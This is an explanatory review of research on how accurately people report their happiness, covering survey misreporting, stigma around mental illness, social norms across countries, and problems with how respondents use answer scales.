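Researchers can also check a rating against the person's own account of their life. Between April and August 2012, trained interviewers in Austria spoke with 500 people for about 45 minutes each about the good and bad things in their lives. Afterwards the participants rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Other people then read the transcripts and rated the participants' lives on the same scale.

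The participants gave themselves an average of 8.54, and the readers gave them 7.71. Readers chose a lower number than the participant in 56% of cases and a higher one in 17%. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.29. Readers rated 40 people at 5 or below, and 15 people rated themselves that low, but only 6 people were in both groups.

Two readers of the same transcript agreed with each other even less than readers agreed with participants, with a correlation of 0.16. Because readers rated the same life story so differently, their disagreement with participants is weak evidence that the participants were hiding something.

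The readers agreed much more when they sorted the interviews into described categories instead of giving numbers. They judged that 23% of participants were happy without major problems and that another 20% were coping well with substantial burdens. The negative side dominated in 15% of the interviews. The rest were in between, including people who showed little emotion and people who kept playing down their troubles. These last two groups strongly tended to rate their lives a 10.

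Some of them may have been giving the answer that would end the conversation soonest. But one mother who rated her life a 10 talked openly about exhaustion, an unplanned pregnancy and the double burden of a job and a small child, as well as her husband's support. Her openness suggests she wasn't trying to hide unhappiness. She probably took the question to be about whether her life was good overall, and thought that it was. Her answer would then not be a misreport, though it would mislead a researcher who took a 10 to mean constant pleasure.

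The participants weren't representative, since earlier participants had recruited about half of them from other households, and 62% were women. They gave their ratings right after a long conversation about their lives, which probably made the ratings match the stories more closely than in an ordinary survey.

### Prescriptions that people don't mention

Unlike happiness, mental illness leaves records that survey answers can be checked against. *Mental Health Stigma* (Bharadwaj, Pai and Suziedelyte, 2017) used a survey of more than 250,000 people aged 45 and over in New South Wales, Australia. The participants had agreed to let researchers link their answers to their health records, so the researchers could see who had collected antidepressants and then didn't mention it.

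The survey asked whether a doctor had ever told them that they had various conditions, and separately which medicines they had taken in the past four weeks. The figures are the percentage of people with a matching prescription who left the condition or the medicine out:

| Condition | Diagnosis left out | Medicine left out |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | 36.5% | 19.6% |
| Heart disease, high blood pressure and related conditions | 17.8% | 13.9% |
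| Diabetes | 11.3% | 12.9% |

People forget things and misread forms, so some omissions are normal. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat how often people leave out other illnesses as a rough measure of ordinary error, and the additional omissions for mental illness as a sign of stigma.

They also checked whether people with depression are simply more careless with forms. Among people who took medicines for both depression and diabetes, 45% left out the mental illness and 14% left out the diabetes. They tested whether some doctors avoid the word "depression", but which doctor a patient saw made no significant difference to the gap between reporting depression and reporting heart disease. To reduce the effect of forgetting, the researchers counted only prescriptions from the past 12 months, and people still left out 32% of mental illness diagnoses and 15% of the others.

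These checks don't fully remove a weakness in the diagnosis figures, which is that the records show prescriptions rather than diagnoses. Doctors sometimes prescribe antidepressants for other problems, and someone who takes them for another reason can truthfully say that no doctor has told them they have depression. In an earlier version of the study, from 2015, Bharadwaj and colleagues call this explanation of their results extremely unlikely. Still, more than half of the people treated only briefly didn't report a diagnosis, compared with about 20% of those treated for a long time, and people treated briefly are the most likely to lack a clear diagnosis.

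The medicine question avoids this problem because the reason for taking a drug doesn't matter. The excess over other illnesses is about 6 percentage points for medicines, compared with about 20 for diagnoses. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate of deliberate or half-deliberate hiding, although ticking the name of a drug may also feel less embarrassing than ticking "depression".

Why hide anything from a survey that promises confidentiality? The 2015 version offers a simple model. Let c be the harm a person expects if others find out, π the probability that they will, and d the discomfort of lying. The person hides the condition when

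c × π > d

In the model, people can't judge the risk of exposure in each situation, so they use an average over many situations. Suppose that exposure would do someone 100 units of harm and lying would do them 2. If the survey carries a 1% risk of exposure, the expected harm of honesty is 1, and honesty is the better choice. But if the person applies the 5% risk they're used to from work and family life, the expected harm is 5, and they lie.

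The participants had given researchers permission to look at their records, though, so lying was a poor way to hide anything from the researchers. Some may have forgotten giving it. Others may have been protecting their own view of themselves, which Bharadwaj and colleagues include in their broad definition of stigma, along with shame, guilt and fear of discrimination. Many participants were retired, so fear of losing a job is unlikely to be the main reason.

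The prescription data are only indirect evidence about happiness scores. They show that people leave out an embarrassing fact about their minds more often than an ordinary fact about their bodies, even on a form. But a person who hides their antidepressant use may truthfully report a life satisfaction of 8, perhaps because the drug works. An unhappy person can also raise their happiness score by a point or two instead of having to either confess or lie outright. That might make misreporting smaller for each person but more common, though the prescription data can't show whether it does.

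### Asking people whether they would tell the truth

Andreoni and colleagues took a more direct approach, asking people both how they would feel after an event and what they would tell a survey about how they felt. The difference between the two answers is self-reported misreporting. If someone expects to feel like a 3 but to answer 4, it is 1.

In April and May 2023 they ran three short surveys on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The surveys covered breakups (1,000 people), the death of a loved one (300 people) and work (306 people). All answers were on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

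People in a relationship imagined that it would end within the next week. They predicted how they would feel on a typical day two months later and how they would answer a happiness question if they took a survey then. People who had gone through a breakup in the past six months answered similar questions about how they had felt shortly afterwards and how they would have answered a survey. The order of the two questions was random.

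| Event | People | Average gap | Would report more than they felt | Would report less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined breakup | 466 | 0.57 | 49% | 13% |
| Remembered breakup | 90 | 0.61 | 43% | 23% |
| Imagined death of a loved one | 240 | 0.49 | 43% | 10% |
| Remembered death of a loved one | 60 | Similar, but not statistically significant | 37% | 17% |

The average gap was 0.01 for an imagined promotion. It was also close to zero for the 39 people who remembered a promotion and the 58 unemployed people who imagined getting their dream job, although these groups were small.

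People expect to overstate their happiness after bad events and to report it accurately after good ones. The gaps of 0.57 and 0.49 are each a little over a third of a standard deviation of the answers people expected to give. Most people don't expect to misreport by much, and the most common result for every event was no difference. But those who did expect to misreport after a bad event mostly expected to overstate their happiness, so their errors don't cancel out.

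### Could the questions have created the gap?

As with the earlier pair of questions about happiness and satisfaction, people may have assumed that two similar questions called for different answers. The second question encouraged this assumption by putting words such as "ACTUALLY" and "SAY IF ASKED" in capitals.

Andreoni and colleagues could test for this because they randomized the order of the two questions. For imagined breakups, the gap appeared in both orders, but it was 0.77 when the question about feelings came first and about half that, 0.38, when the question about reporting came first. People who had just said they would report a 4, for example, seem to have been reluctant to add that they would feel much worse than that.

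A cleaner comparison uses only the first question each person saw, so nobody had a contrast to react to. Half the sample said how they would feel before seeing any mention of reporting, and the other half said what they would report before being asked about their feelings. The gap was 0.73 for imagined breakups and 0.78 for imagined deaths, larger than in the full data, so the capital letters can't be the whole explanation.

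The evidence from remembered events is less conclusive because so few people had recently gone through them. Among first answers only, the gap was 0.80 for deaths but 0.24 for breakups, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. This matters because people may be bad at imagining grief. Someone who pictures a breakup may think of the worst evening and give a 2, then picture a calm survey two months later and give a 3, which would produce a gap without any intention to mislead.

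The researchers tried to correct for this in a second round of the breakup survey by first asking people how likely they were to spend more than an hour a day thinking about the breakup. Asking this first had no detectable effect on the answers. That's somewhat reassuring, but a large study of people who had recently suffered a loss would be much better evidence than a survey of another thousand people imagining one.

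There is also a logical argument for the method. If somebody says they would feel like a 3 but report a 4, anyone who wants to trust their happiness reports has to believe that they're honest about their feelings but wrong about their own honesty. Andreoni and colleagues think that people will, if anything, understate how much they would misreport, because admitting to it is embarrassing too. In that case the true bias would be larger than 0.57. But participants might also have overstated it by repeating the familiar idea that everyone puts on a brave face after a breakup, without knowing whether it applies to them.

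### The coin test

To test whether people can predict their own misreporting at all, the researchers used a task where they knew what honest reports should average. They asked 202 people to flip a coin ten times in private and report the number of heads, with a bonus of 10 cents for each one reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but an honest group should average 5.0 heads, and this group reported an average of 5.59.

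Another 212 people read a description of the task and said what they would report. The 88% who said they would really flip the coin were given an invented result to react to. On average, all 212 predicted that they would report 5.57 heads, an exaggeration of 0.57, which is close to the actual exaggeration of 0.59.

The match is imprecise. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.18, so the two figures could plausibly differ by about a third of a head in either direction, which is more than half of the exaggeration. The test also concerns groups, so it doesn't show that any particular person can predict their own lies. Inflating a number for 10 cents is also different from hiding grief. The participants knew the true number of heads, but people who imagine a bereavement have to guess how they would feel before they can say whether they would misreport it.

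People who imagined fewer than four heads said they would add 1.16 heads on average, those who imagined four to six said they would add 0.49, and those who imagined more than six said they would add only 0.09. They expected to inflate the result more when the true result was worse. The happiness surveys show a similar pattern, with large gaps after breakups and deaths and none after promotions.

Andreoni and colleagues also looked for signs that the same habit affects ordinary happiness answers. They compared people who expected to feel equally happy after an event but differed in how much they expected to overstate that happiness. In six of seven comparisons, those who expected to overstate more also reported being happier now, and four of these results were statistically significant. This would happen if they were already overstating their current happiness. But every survey first asked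 about current happiness on the same 1 to 7 scale, so some people may have stayed close to their first number when asked what they would tell a later survey.

### How well people recover from bad events

If people overstate their happiness after a loss, they will appear to recover from it better than they do. Psychologists have often found that people expect bad events to hurt more than those events later seem to. The usual explanation is that people are poor at predicting their feelings and underestimate how well they will adapt.

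The new surveys showed the same thing. People who imagined a breakup predicted a rating of 2.79 afterwards, while those who had recently had one reported 4.23, a difference of 1.44 points. For the death of a loved one, the figures were 2.58 and 4.82, a difference of about 2.23.

Subtracting the misreporting that respondents admitted reduces the apparent error by 0.57 points for breakups and 0.49 for deaths. On these figures, misreporting would account for 40% of the error about breakups and 22% of the error about deaths. With first answers only, the shares rise to 51% and 35%. Most of the error about deaths remains in either case, so people probably do cope better than they expect, though perhaps by less than the raw answers suggest.

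Even the corrected figures compare different people. Those who imagined a breakup were still in a relationship, while those who had been through one may have left a relationship that was already making them miserable, so the breakup reduced their happiness less. Some may also have started using the scale differently after the breakup.

Economists who use reported happiness to put a price on misfortune could set it too low if people overstate their happiness after a bad event but not after receiving money. Suppose the event and a payment of $100 together leave reported happiness unchanged. The estimated harm would be $100, but the true figure would be higher. A system that learns from the same answers would also underestimate the harm.

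### Is wanting to look good a bias or a trait?

An older method is meant to identify people who flatter themselves. Psychologists give them a list of statements that sound admirable but are rarely true without exception, such as "I will never live off other people". People who agree with many of them score high on social desirability. If high scorers also report more life satisfaction, one natural interpretation is that they're exaggerating both their virtues and their satisfaction.

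Social desirability scores usually correlate modestly with self-reported well-being. Caputo (2017), in *Social Desirability Bias in self-reported well-being Measures*, surveyed 170 Italians online and found correlations with life satisfaction, gratitude and loneliness that ranged from 0.235 to 0.309 in absolute value, with high scorers reporting less loneliness. Social desirability did not correlate significantly with a separate measure of happiness. After controlling for age, education, employment and similar factors, it explained only about 3% of the differences in life satisfaction.

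Lv, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *How social desirability impacts life satisfaction among Chinese youth*, found a correlation of 0.30 in a much larger sample of 1,200 people aged 12 to 24. They interpret it in the opposite way, arguing that people who care about behaving well develop more mental toughness and emotional intelligence, which make them more satisfied with life.

A woman may claim to be more helpful and more satisfied than she is, or she may really be helpful, have good friends as a result, and be satisfied with her life. Both explanations predict the same correlation. Lv and colleagues can't tell them apart with their data, because they also measured toughness and emotional intelligence with questionnaires, and people may flatter themselves on those too.

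Evidence from other people is more useful here. Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, describes a 1983 study in which McCrae and Costa compared social desirability scores with personality ratings from both the respondents and their spouses. People with high scores really did differ in personality, for example by being less prone to negative emotions. A spouse can be too generous, but has less reason than the respondent to make the respondent look good.

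Uziel's *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales* (2010) used six criteria to review the evidence and concluded that scales meant to detect deliberate image management don't measure response style well. Uziel suggested that high scorers have good self-control around other people, and do what's appropriate because they can manage their behaviour, not because they crave approval.

Perinelli tested this idea with 2,648 Dutch people who answered the same ten questions every year from 2019 to 2024. After correction for measurement error, their scores in different years correlated at 0.89 to 0.95, so the tendency is about as stable as a personality trait. In a smaller group of 981 people, those whose scores rose more over the years were more satisfied with their jobs in 2024, even after controlling for personality. Their starting scores were not significantly related to job satisfaction.

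Perinelli takes this as support for Uziel, but stability doesn't distinguish the two readings, because people can have a lifelong habit of flattering themselves. The link with job satisfaction doesn't help much either, because someone who starts describing their own behaviour more generously may start describing their job more generously too.

A newer approach, by Alexander and colleagues, separates the lasting trait from what people do in a particular survey. It asks them directly whether they made sure their answers met others' expectations. It has the same strength and weakness as Andreoni and colleagues' method, because both rely on people to admit when they answered dishonestly.

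The dispute matters because some researchers have used social desirability scores to correct wellbeing answers, lowering the reported satisfaction of people with high scores. If the scores partly measure self-control and kindness, the correction makes people with those qualities look less happy than they are. It also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

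## Norms about happiness across countries and groups

A social norm could produce a bias that everyone shares. If people in a country agree that a decent person is cheerful, or at least doesn't complain, they may all overstate their happiness, and no comparison within that country will reveal it. The bias is also hard to measure by comparing countries with different norms, because a norm about happiness can change how happy people are as well as how they answer.

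### How hiding could sustain itself

Suppose 40% of the people in an office are having a miserable month, and three in four of them hide it. Their colleagues see only 10% who are miserable. Each unhappy person concludes that she is unusual and finds her unhappiness more embarrassing to admit, so some who were open about it start hiding it too. Once nine in ten hide it, only 4% are visibly miserable, and misery looks like a rare personal failing even though it is as common as before. If only one in four had hidden it at the start, people would have seen 30% and had little reason to start hiding.

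In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately depart from a norm but each believes that the others follow it. Jordan, Monin and colleagues (2011) tested several steps of this process in *Misery Has More Company Than People Think*. Participants said their negative emotions were more private or hidden than their positive ones. According to Psychology in Action's *Underestimating How Often Others Experience Negative Emotions May Lead to Increased Loneliness*, negative experiences happened in private almost twice as often as positive ones, and people deliberately hid them three times as often.

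Participants also underestimated how many of their peers had common negative experiences, but not how many had common positive ones. They made the same mistake about peers they knew well, partly because those peers suppressed their negative feelings. People put on a brave face themselves but don't fully allow for others doing the same. According to the magazine The Psychologist, Jordan's likely explanation is that people pay too little attention to the situation when they judge someone else's behaviour. For example, they may assume that a colleague who laughs at lunch is a cheerful person, when the colleague may be laughing because they are in company.

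People who thought negative experiences were rarer among their peers were also lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. This fits the last step, in which people conclude that their own unhappiness is abnormal. But lonely people have fewer friends to hear troubles from, so the loneliness may have come first. These results also don't show that people hide their unhappiness more once they think they're alone in it, which would have to happen for the process to sustain itself. *Beyond Personal Empathy*, a study of attitudes after a war, found a loosely similar pattern. People who thought it was risky to talk about the war were more likely to see their own empathy for others' experiences of it as exceptional, but the correlations were only about 0.20 to 0.26.

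*The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), a replication of two of Jordan's studies, distinguishes underestimating how common other people's emotions are from overestimating how intense they are. *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in studies of 2,866 people that participants rated others' emotions as more intense than those others did. Someone can make both mistakes at once, by thinking that few colleagues are sad but overestimating how sad the one who looks upset is. However, if upset people play down their feelings when they rate themselves, the observers' higher ratings could be more accurate.

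*Revisiting "Most People Are Happy"* claims that most people think others are much less happy than they are, which seems to contradict Jordan and colleagues. Perhaps people picture struggling strangers when they think of the population and smiling friends when they think of their peers. If so, the comparison with peers would be what sustains a norm.

### What pressure does to feelings

Bastian, Kuppens and colleagues (2012), in *Feeling Bad About Being Sad*, asked 122 Australian and 100 Japanese students how strongly others expected them not to feel depressed, sad, anxious or stressed. Students who felt more of this pressure reported more frequent and more intense negative emotions, more depression and lower life satisfaction. Bastian and colleagues think sad people who believe they shouldn't be sad also think less of themselves, which makes them sadder. They acknowledge that sadness could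 instead cause the pressure, if sad people attract more criticism for being sad.

In an experiment with 54 Australian students, some read a made-up news article claiming that negative emotions spread to other people and harm them, and the rest read that negative emotions don't spread. All of them then wrote about a time when they had felt terrible. Average negative mood rose from 1.24 to 1.72 in the first group, but only from 1.40 to 1.48 in the second.

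If social pressure only made people hide their feelings, the group that read the alarming article should have reported less negative emotion than the group that read the reassuring one. They reported more, so the article probably did make them feel worse. If they also hid some of that feeling, the real effect was larger than the reported one. But the mood questionnaire included "guilty" and "ashamed", and an article about harming your friends could raise those ratings without any general norm about happiness. The difference may also have arisen because the reassuring article improved mood, rather than because the alarming one worsened it. A further experiment with 86 students added a neutral article about fertiliser, and Bastian and colleagues count it as more evidence that pressure causes negative feelings.

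So pressure can affect both parts of a report. Suppose that one more point of felt pressure changes true wellbeing, h, by α and reporting bias, b, by β. The reported number then changes by α + β. Here are some made-up cases:

| Effect of pressure | α | β | Change in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People feel worse and admit it | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| People feel much worse and hide half of it | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
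| People feel worse and hide all of it | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| People feel the same but overstate their happiness | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| People feel better and say so | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

A correlation between pressure and reported happiness can at best show what is in the last column. It can't distinguish the first case from the second, or the fourth from the fifth. In the third case, the norm is harmful but doesn't change the reports. Comparisons between countries are even harder, because countries with different norms also differ in wealth, health and much else that affects happiness.

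### Felt pressure in 40 countries

In *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, Dejonckheere, Rhee and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries. Participants rated how much their society pressures people to feel happy and how much it disapproves of depression and anxiety. They also reported their life satisfaction, how often and how intensely they felt eight emotions, and their symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. The researchers measured each country's happiness by its average answer to Gallup's ladder question in the 2019 World Happiness Report. These averages ranged from 4.19 in Uganda to 7.49 in the Netherlands.

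Within countries, people who felt more pressure generally reported worse wellbeing:

| Correlation with | Pressure to be happy | Pressure not to be depressed or anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Frequency of positive emotions | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Frequency of negative emotions | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The averages don't show the large differences between countries. People who felt more pressure to be happy reported significantly more frequent negative emotions in 36 of the 40 countries. But they were significantly less satisfied with life in only 10 countries, and they were more satisfied in 5.

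The relations were mostly stronger in happier nations. Dejonckheere and colleagues suggest that a sad person feels worse when everyone else seems to meet the standard effortlessly. This is plausible, but differences in reporting could produce the same pattern. Suppose pressure harms Dutch and Ugandan students equally, so that α is the same in both countries, but the Dutch admit the harm and the Ugandans hide it. The relation would then look strong in the Netherlands and weak in Uganda.

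Dejonckheere and colleagues also expected people in happier nations to feel more pressure on average, but they found no significant relation. This is evidence against the idea that some nations rank highly mainly because their citizens feel pressed to sound happy, since felt pressure should then have been clearly higher in those nations.

The evidence isn't strong. The correlations between average pressure and national happiness were around 0.25, and with only 40 countries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. Almost nine in ten participants were taking a psychology course, and their average age was 22, while the national happiness scores came from representative samples. People may also fail to notice a norm they have followed all their lives, so someone who has always answered "fine, thanks" may not feel any pressure to say it.

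Correlations within countries don't settle the matter either. People who felt more pressure reported less happiness, so hiding unhappiness can't have been the stronger effect among them. But if a norm raises everyone's answer by half a point, whether or not they feel pressured, it raises the national average without changing these correlations.

Students in happier nations were more satisfied with their lives on average, but they didn't report significantly better emotions or fewer symptoms. Dejonckheere and colleagues point out that the ladder measures judgements rather than feelings, which could explain the difference without inflation. But inflation could also explain it, if people find it easier to overstate a general judgement than to deny particular symptoms.

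### Norms that push answers down

Some norms discourage people from sounding happy. Bastian and colleagues cite research suggesting that Japanese culture values acceptance, emotional balance and even hardship, and that the pursuit of happiness often has "immoral" connotations there. A Japanese student may therefore hesitate to agree that the conditions of her life are excellent, because agreeing would sound like boasting. Her b, in the notation used here, would then be negative.

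In a comparison of Australian and Japanese students, the Japanese students reported lower life satisfaction (4.62 versus 4.96), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in depression or in how often and how intensely they felt negative emotions. If the Japanese students' lives were simply going worse, you would expect some sign of it in their moods.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is that the Japanese students preferred answers near the middle of the scale. The middle of the satisfaction scale is 4, so this preference would lower an average of about 5. It would hardly affect the answers about negative emotions, which were already close to the middle of their 1 to 9 scale.

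Or the students may have judged their lives by different ideals. Psychologists use the term "ideal affect" for the feelings that people want to have. The term appears in the title of a 2007 article by Tsai, which Dejonckheere and colleagues cite to support the claim that people readily adopt their society's standards for emotions. If so, a norm can become part of what a person wants without causing any misreporting. Someone who values calm may be content with a quiet day with little joy, and her low score for joy would be accurate. Another person may feel the same calm but think that a good life should be exciting, and truthfully report that he's dissatisfied.

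Modesty may also help explain why people in some poorer countries seem to report lower wellbeing to interviewers, as the earlier conference paper found. They may think it rude to sound too pleased with their lives, or unwise to seem well off in front of a stranger. But if people in one country report less happiness than people in another, modesty and real unhappiness are equally possible explanations.

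### Suicide in happy places

Some people suspect that suicide rates reveal misery that happiness surveys miss. *Dark contrasts* (Daly, Oswald and colleagues, 2011) describes the "paradox of high rates of suicide in happy places". Perhaps many people in these places say they're happy but are hiding how they feel.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the pattern. Suicide is so rare that its rate is a poor guide to how the average person feels. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people, and one has 1,000 suicides a year while the other has 1,500. Even if each of the extra 500 people had felt like a 1 but answered 9 on a survey, the national average would have been only 0.0004 points too high. Far more people would have to be hiding their misery to explain a happy country's score, and we can't tell from the suicide rate whether they are.

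Comparing individuals also gives a different picture from comparing places. In the 2001 study mentioned earlier, people who gave low ratings had a higher risk of suicide, so their answers were informative. Both patterns can be true if unhappy people suffer more when those around them are happy. This would explain the paradox without any misreporting, and it assumes that the neighbours' reported happiness is real.

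The paradox may depend on which places researchers compare. Dejonckheere and colleagues point to research in which comparisons of large areas don't always agree with comparisons of people's immediate surroundings. They cite *Dark contrasts* and a 2019 article by Pendergast, Wadsworth and Kubrin, who ask in their title whether there really is a paradox.

### Rankings that change with the survey

If each country had a fixed habit of overstating or understating its happiness, different surveys should at least rank the countries in a similar order. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the Gallup World Poll with two other international surveys, the World Values Survey and the newer Global Flourishing Study:

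| Comparison | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and ladder, both from Gallup | 0.92 |
| Satisfaction and ladder, both from Global Flourishing | Just under 0.6 |
| Ladder, Gallup and Global Flourishing | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction, World Values and Gallup | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction, World Values and Global Flourishing | 0.56 |
| Satisfaction from World Values, ladder from Global Flourishing | 0.75 |

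Question wording alone can't explain why the surveys rank countries differently. The World Values satisfaction ranking agrees better with Global Flourishing's ladder ranking than with its satisfaction ranking. Real changes in people's lives don't seem to explain the differences either, since Gallup's ladder results are very stable from year to year. The comparisons with Global Flourishing cover only 21 or 22 countries, so each correlation is imprecise, but some of the disagreements are too large to dismiss.

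In the Global Flourishing Study, Egypt came near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, although the same people answered both questions. Egyptians at every step of the ladder most often rated their satisfaction 10. In Tanzania, people who put themselves at 0 on the ladder most often answered 0 for satisfaction too, but nearly half as many answered 10. Politeness alone is unlikely to explain these answers. Some people may have misunderstood the questions or answered almost at random.

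Question placement might matter too. Gallup asked about satisfaction near the end of the interview, long after the ladder question. Global Flourishing asked the two questions close together and told people to keep thinking of the ladder when they rated their satisfaction. As in the experiment by Schwarz and Strack, people may have assumed that two similar questions must mean different things. That might explain why the two rankings differ more in Global Flourishing, but not why Egypt is affected so much more than Japan, where people tended to give similar answers to both questions.

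The unstable rankings are hard to explain with any simple theory of national norms, because a norm that makes Egyptians sound happier should do so in every survey. To explain these results, the norm would have to interact with the wording, the interviewer or the rest of the questionnaire. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* lists norms about self-expression as one of several possible influences, but finds no single cause.

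The factors associated with life evaluations within a country are much more stable. The study used the Global Flourishing data to estimate how 15 characteristics, such as income, unemployment, marriage and exercise, relate to answers in each of 22 countries. It made separate estimates for satisfaction and the ladder, giving 330 pairs. The two questions mostly gave similar results, even in Egypt, and the study reports strong statistical disagreement for only one pair, gender in Tanzania.

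This is partly because the model gives each country its own baseline, which absorbs any norm that raises everyone's answer equally. Egypt's rank can therefore change while the satisfaction gap between employed and unemployed Egyptians stays about the same. But as with survey modes, agreement between the two questions doesn't rule out a bias in both, for example if unemployed people are more ashamed of being unhappy.

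## Whether people use the answer scale in the same way

Survey answers can mislead even when everyone is honest, because two equally satisfied people can give different numbers. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) compares them to two teachers who agree that an essay is among the best in the class but give it different marks because one grades more strictly than the other.

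Economists call the rule that turns a person's satisfaction into a number the reporting function. If s is the satisfaction itself and f is the reporting function, then true wellbeing on the person's own scale, h, is f(s), and the reported number is

r = f(s) + b

Hiding the truth affects b. Scale use affects f, so comparisons can go wrong even if b is zero for everybody. This can happen in several ways:

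| Problem | Example | Comparisons at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The steps differ in size | Going from 3 to 4 means more than going from 8 to 9 | Averages of groups, and how much one event matters compared with another |
| People have different standards | One person's 6 is another's 8 | Between people, and between groups if their standards differ on average |
| A person's standard changes | An 8 means more after emigrating than before | The same person over time, and national trends |
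| Some people use only a few numbers | Someone who feels like an 8 answers 10 | Between groups with different levels of education |

### When the result depends on the labels

Suppose everyone in group A answers 2 on a three-point scale, while half of group B answers 1 and the other half answers 3. Which group is happier depends on how much each answer is worth:

| Value of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average of A | Average of B | Ahead |
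|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

The answers can't show which row is right, even if all respondents use the scale in exactly the same way.

Some comparisons don't have this problem. If half of B answered 2 and half answered 3, B would be ahead with any values that keep the answers in order. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give a general test. For each answer, it compares the share of each group that chose that answer or a lower one. If one group's share is never larger than the other's, no relabelling can put the other group ahead. In the original example, A has the smaller share at 1 (nobody, compared with half of B), but B has the smaller share at 2 (half, compared with everybody in A), so relabelling can reverse the comparison.

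Kaiser and Vendrik apply this to the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth doesn't raise average happiness in the long run. As the US got richer between 1973 and 2006, Americans became less likely to call themselves either "not too happy" or "very happy". On the estimates, a doubling of income per head would go with a fall of about 2 percentage points in the share answering "not too happy" and about 4 in the share answering "very happy". If the three answers are equally far apart, average happiness fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. It rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But the rise isn't statistically significant even under the most extreme relabelling, which treats "pretty happy" and "very happy" as the same.

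### Feelings within a category

Relabelling assumes that people who give the same answer feel the same on average, whichever group they belong to, but they may not. Suppose everyone whose feelings are between 1.5 and 2.5 answers 2, and everyone above that answers 3. Everyone in group A is at 2.4, while half of group B is at 1.6 and the other half is at 2.6. A's true average is 2.4 and B's is 2.1, but A's answers average 2 and B's average 2.5. No relabelling would put A ahead, even though A is happier on average.

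Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, conclude that ranking two groups by average happiness without further assumptions requires conditions so strong that real data will probably never meet them. They stress that this is true even if everyone has the same reporting function.

Researchers usually also assume that feelings in each group follow a bell curve. They can then use a method called ordered probit to estimate each curve's average and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this settles which group is happier on average only if both curves have exactly the same spread. If one is wider, some way of stretching the scale will reverse the ranking.

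To see why, let z be a person's position on the estimated bell curve, and suppose their real happiness is e^(cz), so that each step up the scale is larger than the one before. A group whose curve has average μ and standard deviation σ then has average happiness e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). A wider spread raises this average, because the stretching makes the happiest people count for more. If A has the higher μ but B has the wider spread, the two groups tie when

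c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

Suppose A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has 0.9 and 1.2. Then c is about 0.45, and B overtakes A if each one-point step is more than about 1.6 times as large as the step below it. If B's standard deviation is 1.01 instead, c is almost 10, and each step would have to be about 21,000 times as large as the one below. Both reversals are possible, but only the first is remotely plausible.

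*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* reports that stretching the scale in plausible ways reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. In an earlier version, Bond and Lang replaced the bell curve with a lognormal one, which has a long tail on one side. This alone changed the conclusions about whether men had become happier relative to women and whether Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods, had made people happier.

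The result concerns averages. Stretching the scale doesn't change a ranking of medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle.

### How uneven the steps are

Almost any ranking of averages can be reversed in principle, so it is more useful to ask how strange the scale would have to be for that to happen. Kaiser and Vendrik checked the effects of standard demographic variables in a large German household survey and found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all of them. Where relabelling alone can't produce a reversal, they call Bond and Lang's reversals highly speculative, because the answers don't show how feelings vary within a category. That's true, but it's equally a reason not to assume the variation is harmless.

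Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, measured life satisfaction both in separate categories and on a continuous scale. Its estimated relations with other variables were nearly identical under the two measures, which suggests that variation within categories distorts such estimates little in practice.

They also measured how uneven people's scales are. They asked 1,127 people in the US and the UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange the eleven numbers along a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. Unevenness is

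C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation of the gaps

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17 in the researchers' preferred analysis. The values 1, 2 and 4 in the example above have a C of 0.33, and the relabelling that cancels the fall in American happiness has a C of 0.36, about twice the average. But Kaiser and Vendrik think people use three-option scales less evenly than longer ones, so 0.36 may not be unusual for a question with three answers.

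The task was hard, and the numbers started in random positions with an average C of about 0.3. People who barely moved them would therefore have seemed to have very uneven scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected for this, and three other methods gave similar results. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which shows whether each extra point corresponds to about the same number of centimetres.

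Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, covering more than 28,000 estimates. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some rescaling, and about 25% under a plausible one. The risk is concentrated in statistically weak results. Of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any rescaling that kept the answers in order.

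The relative size of effects is less certain. The ratio of unemployment's effect to income's effect varied substantially even under plausible rescalings. An economist can therefore be fairly confident that losing a job lowers life satisfaction, but much less confident about how much money would make up for it.

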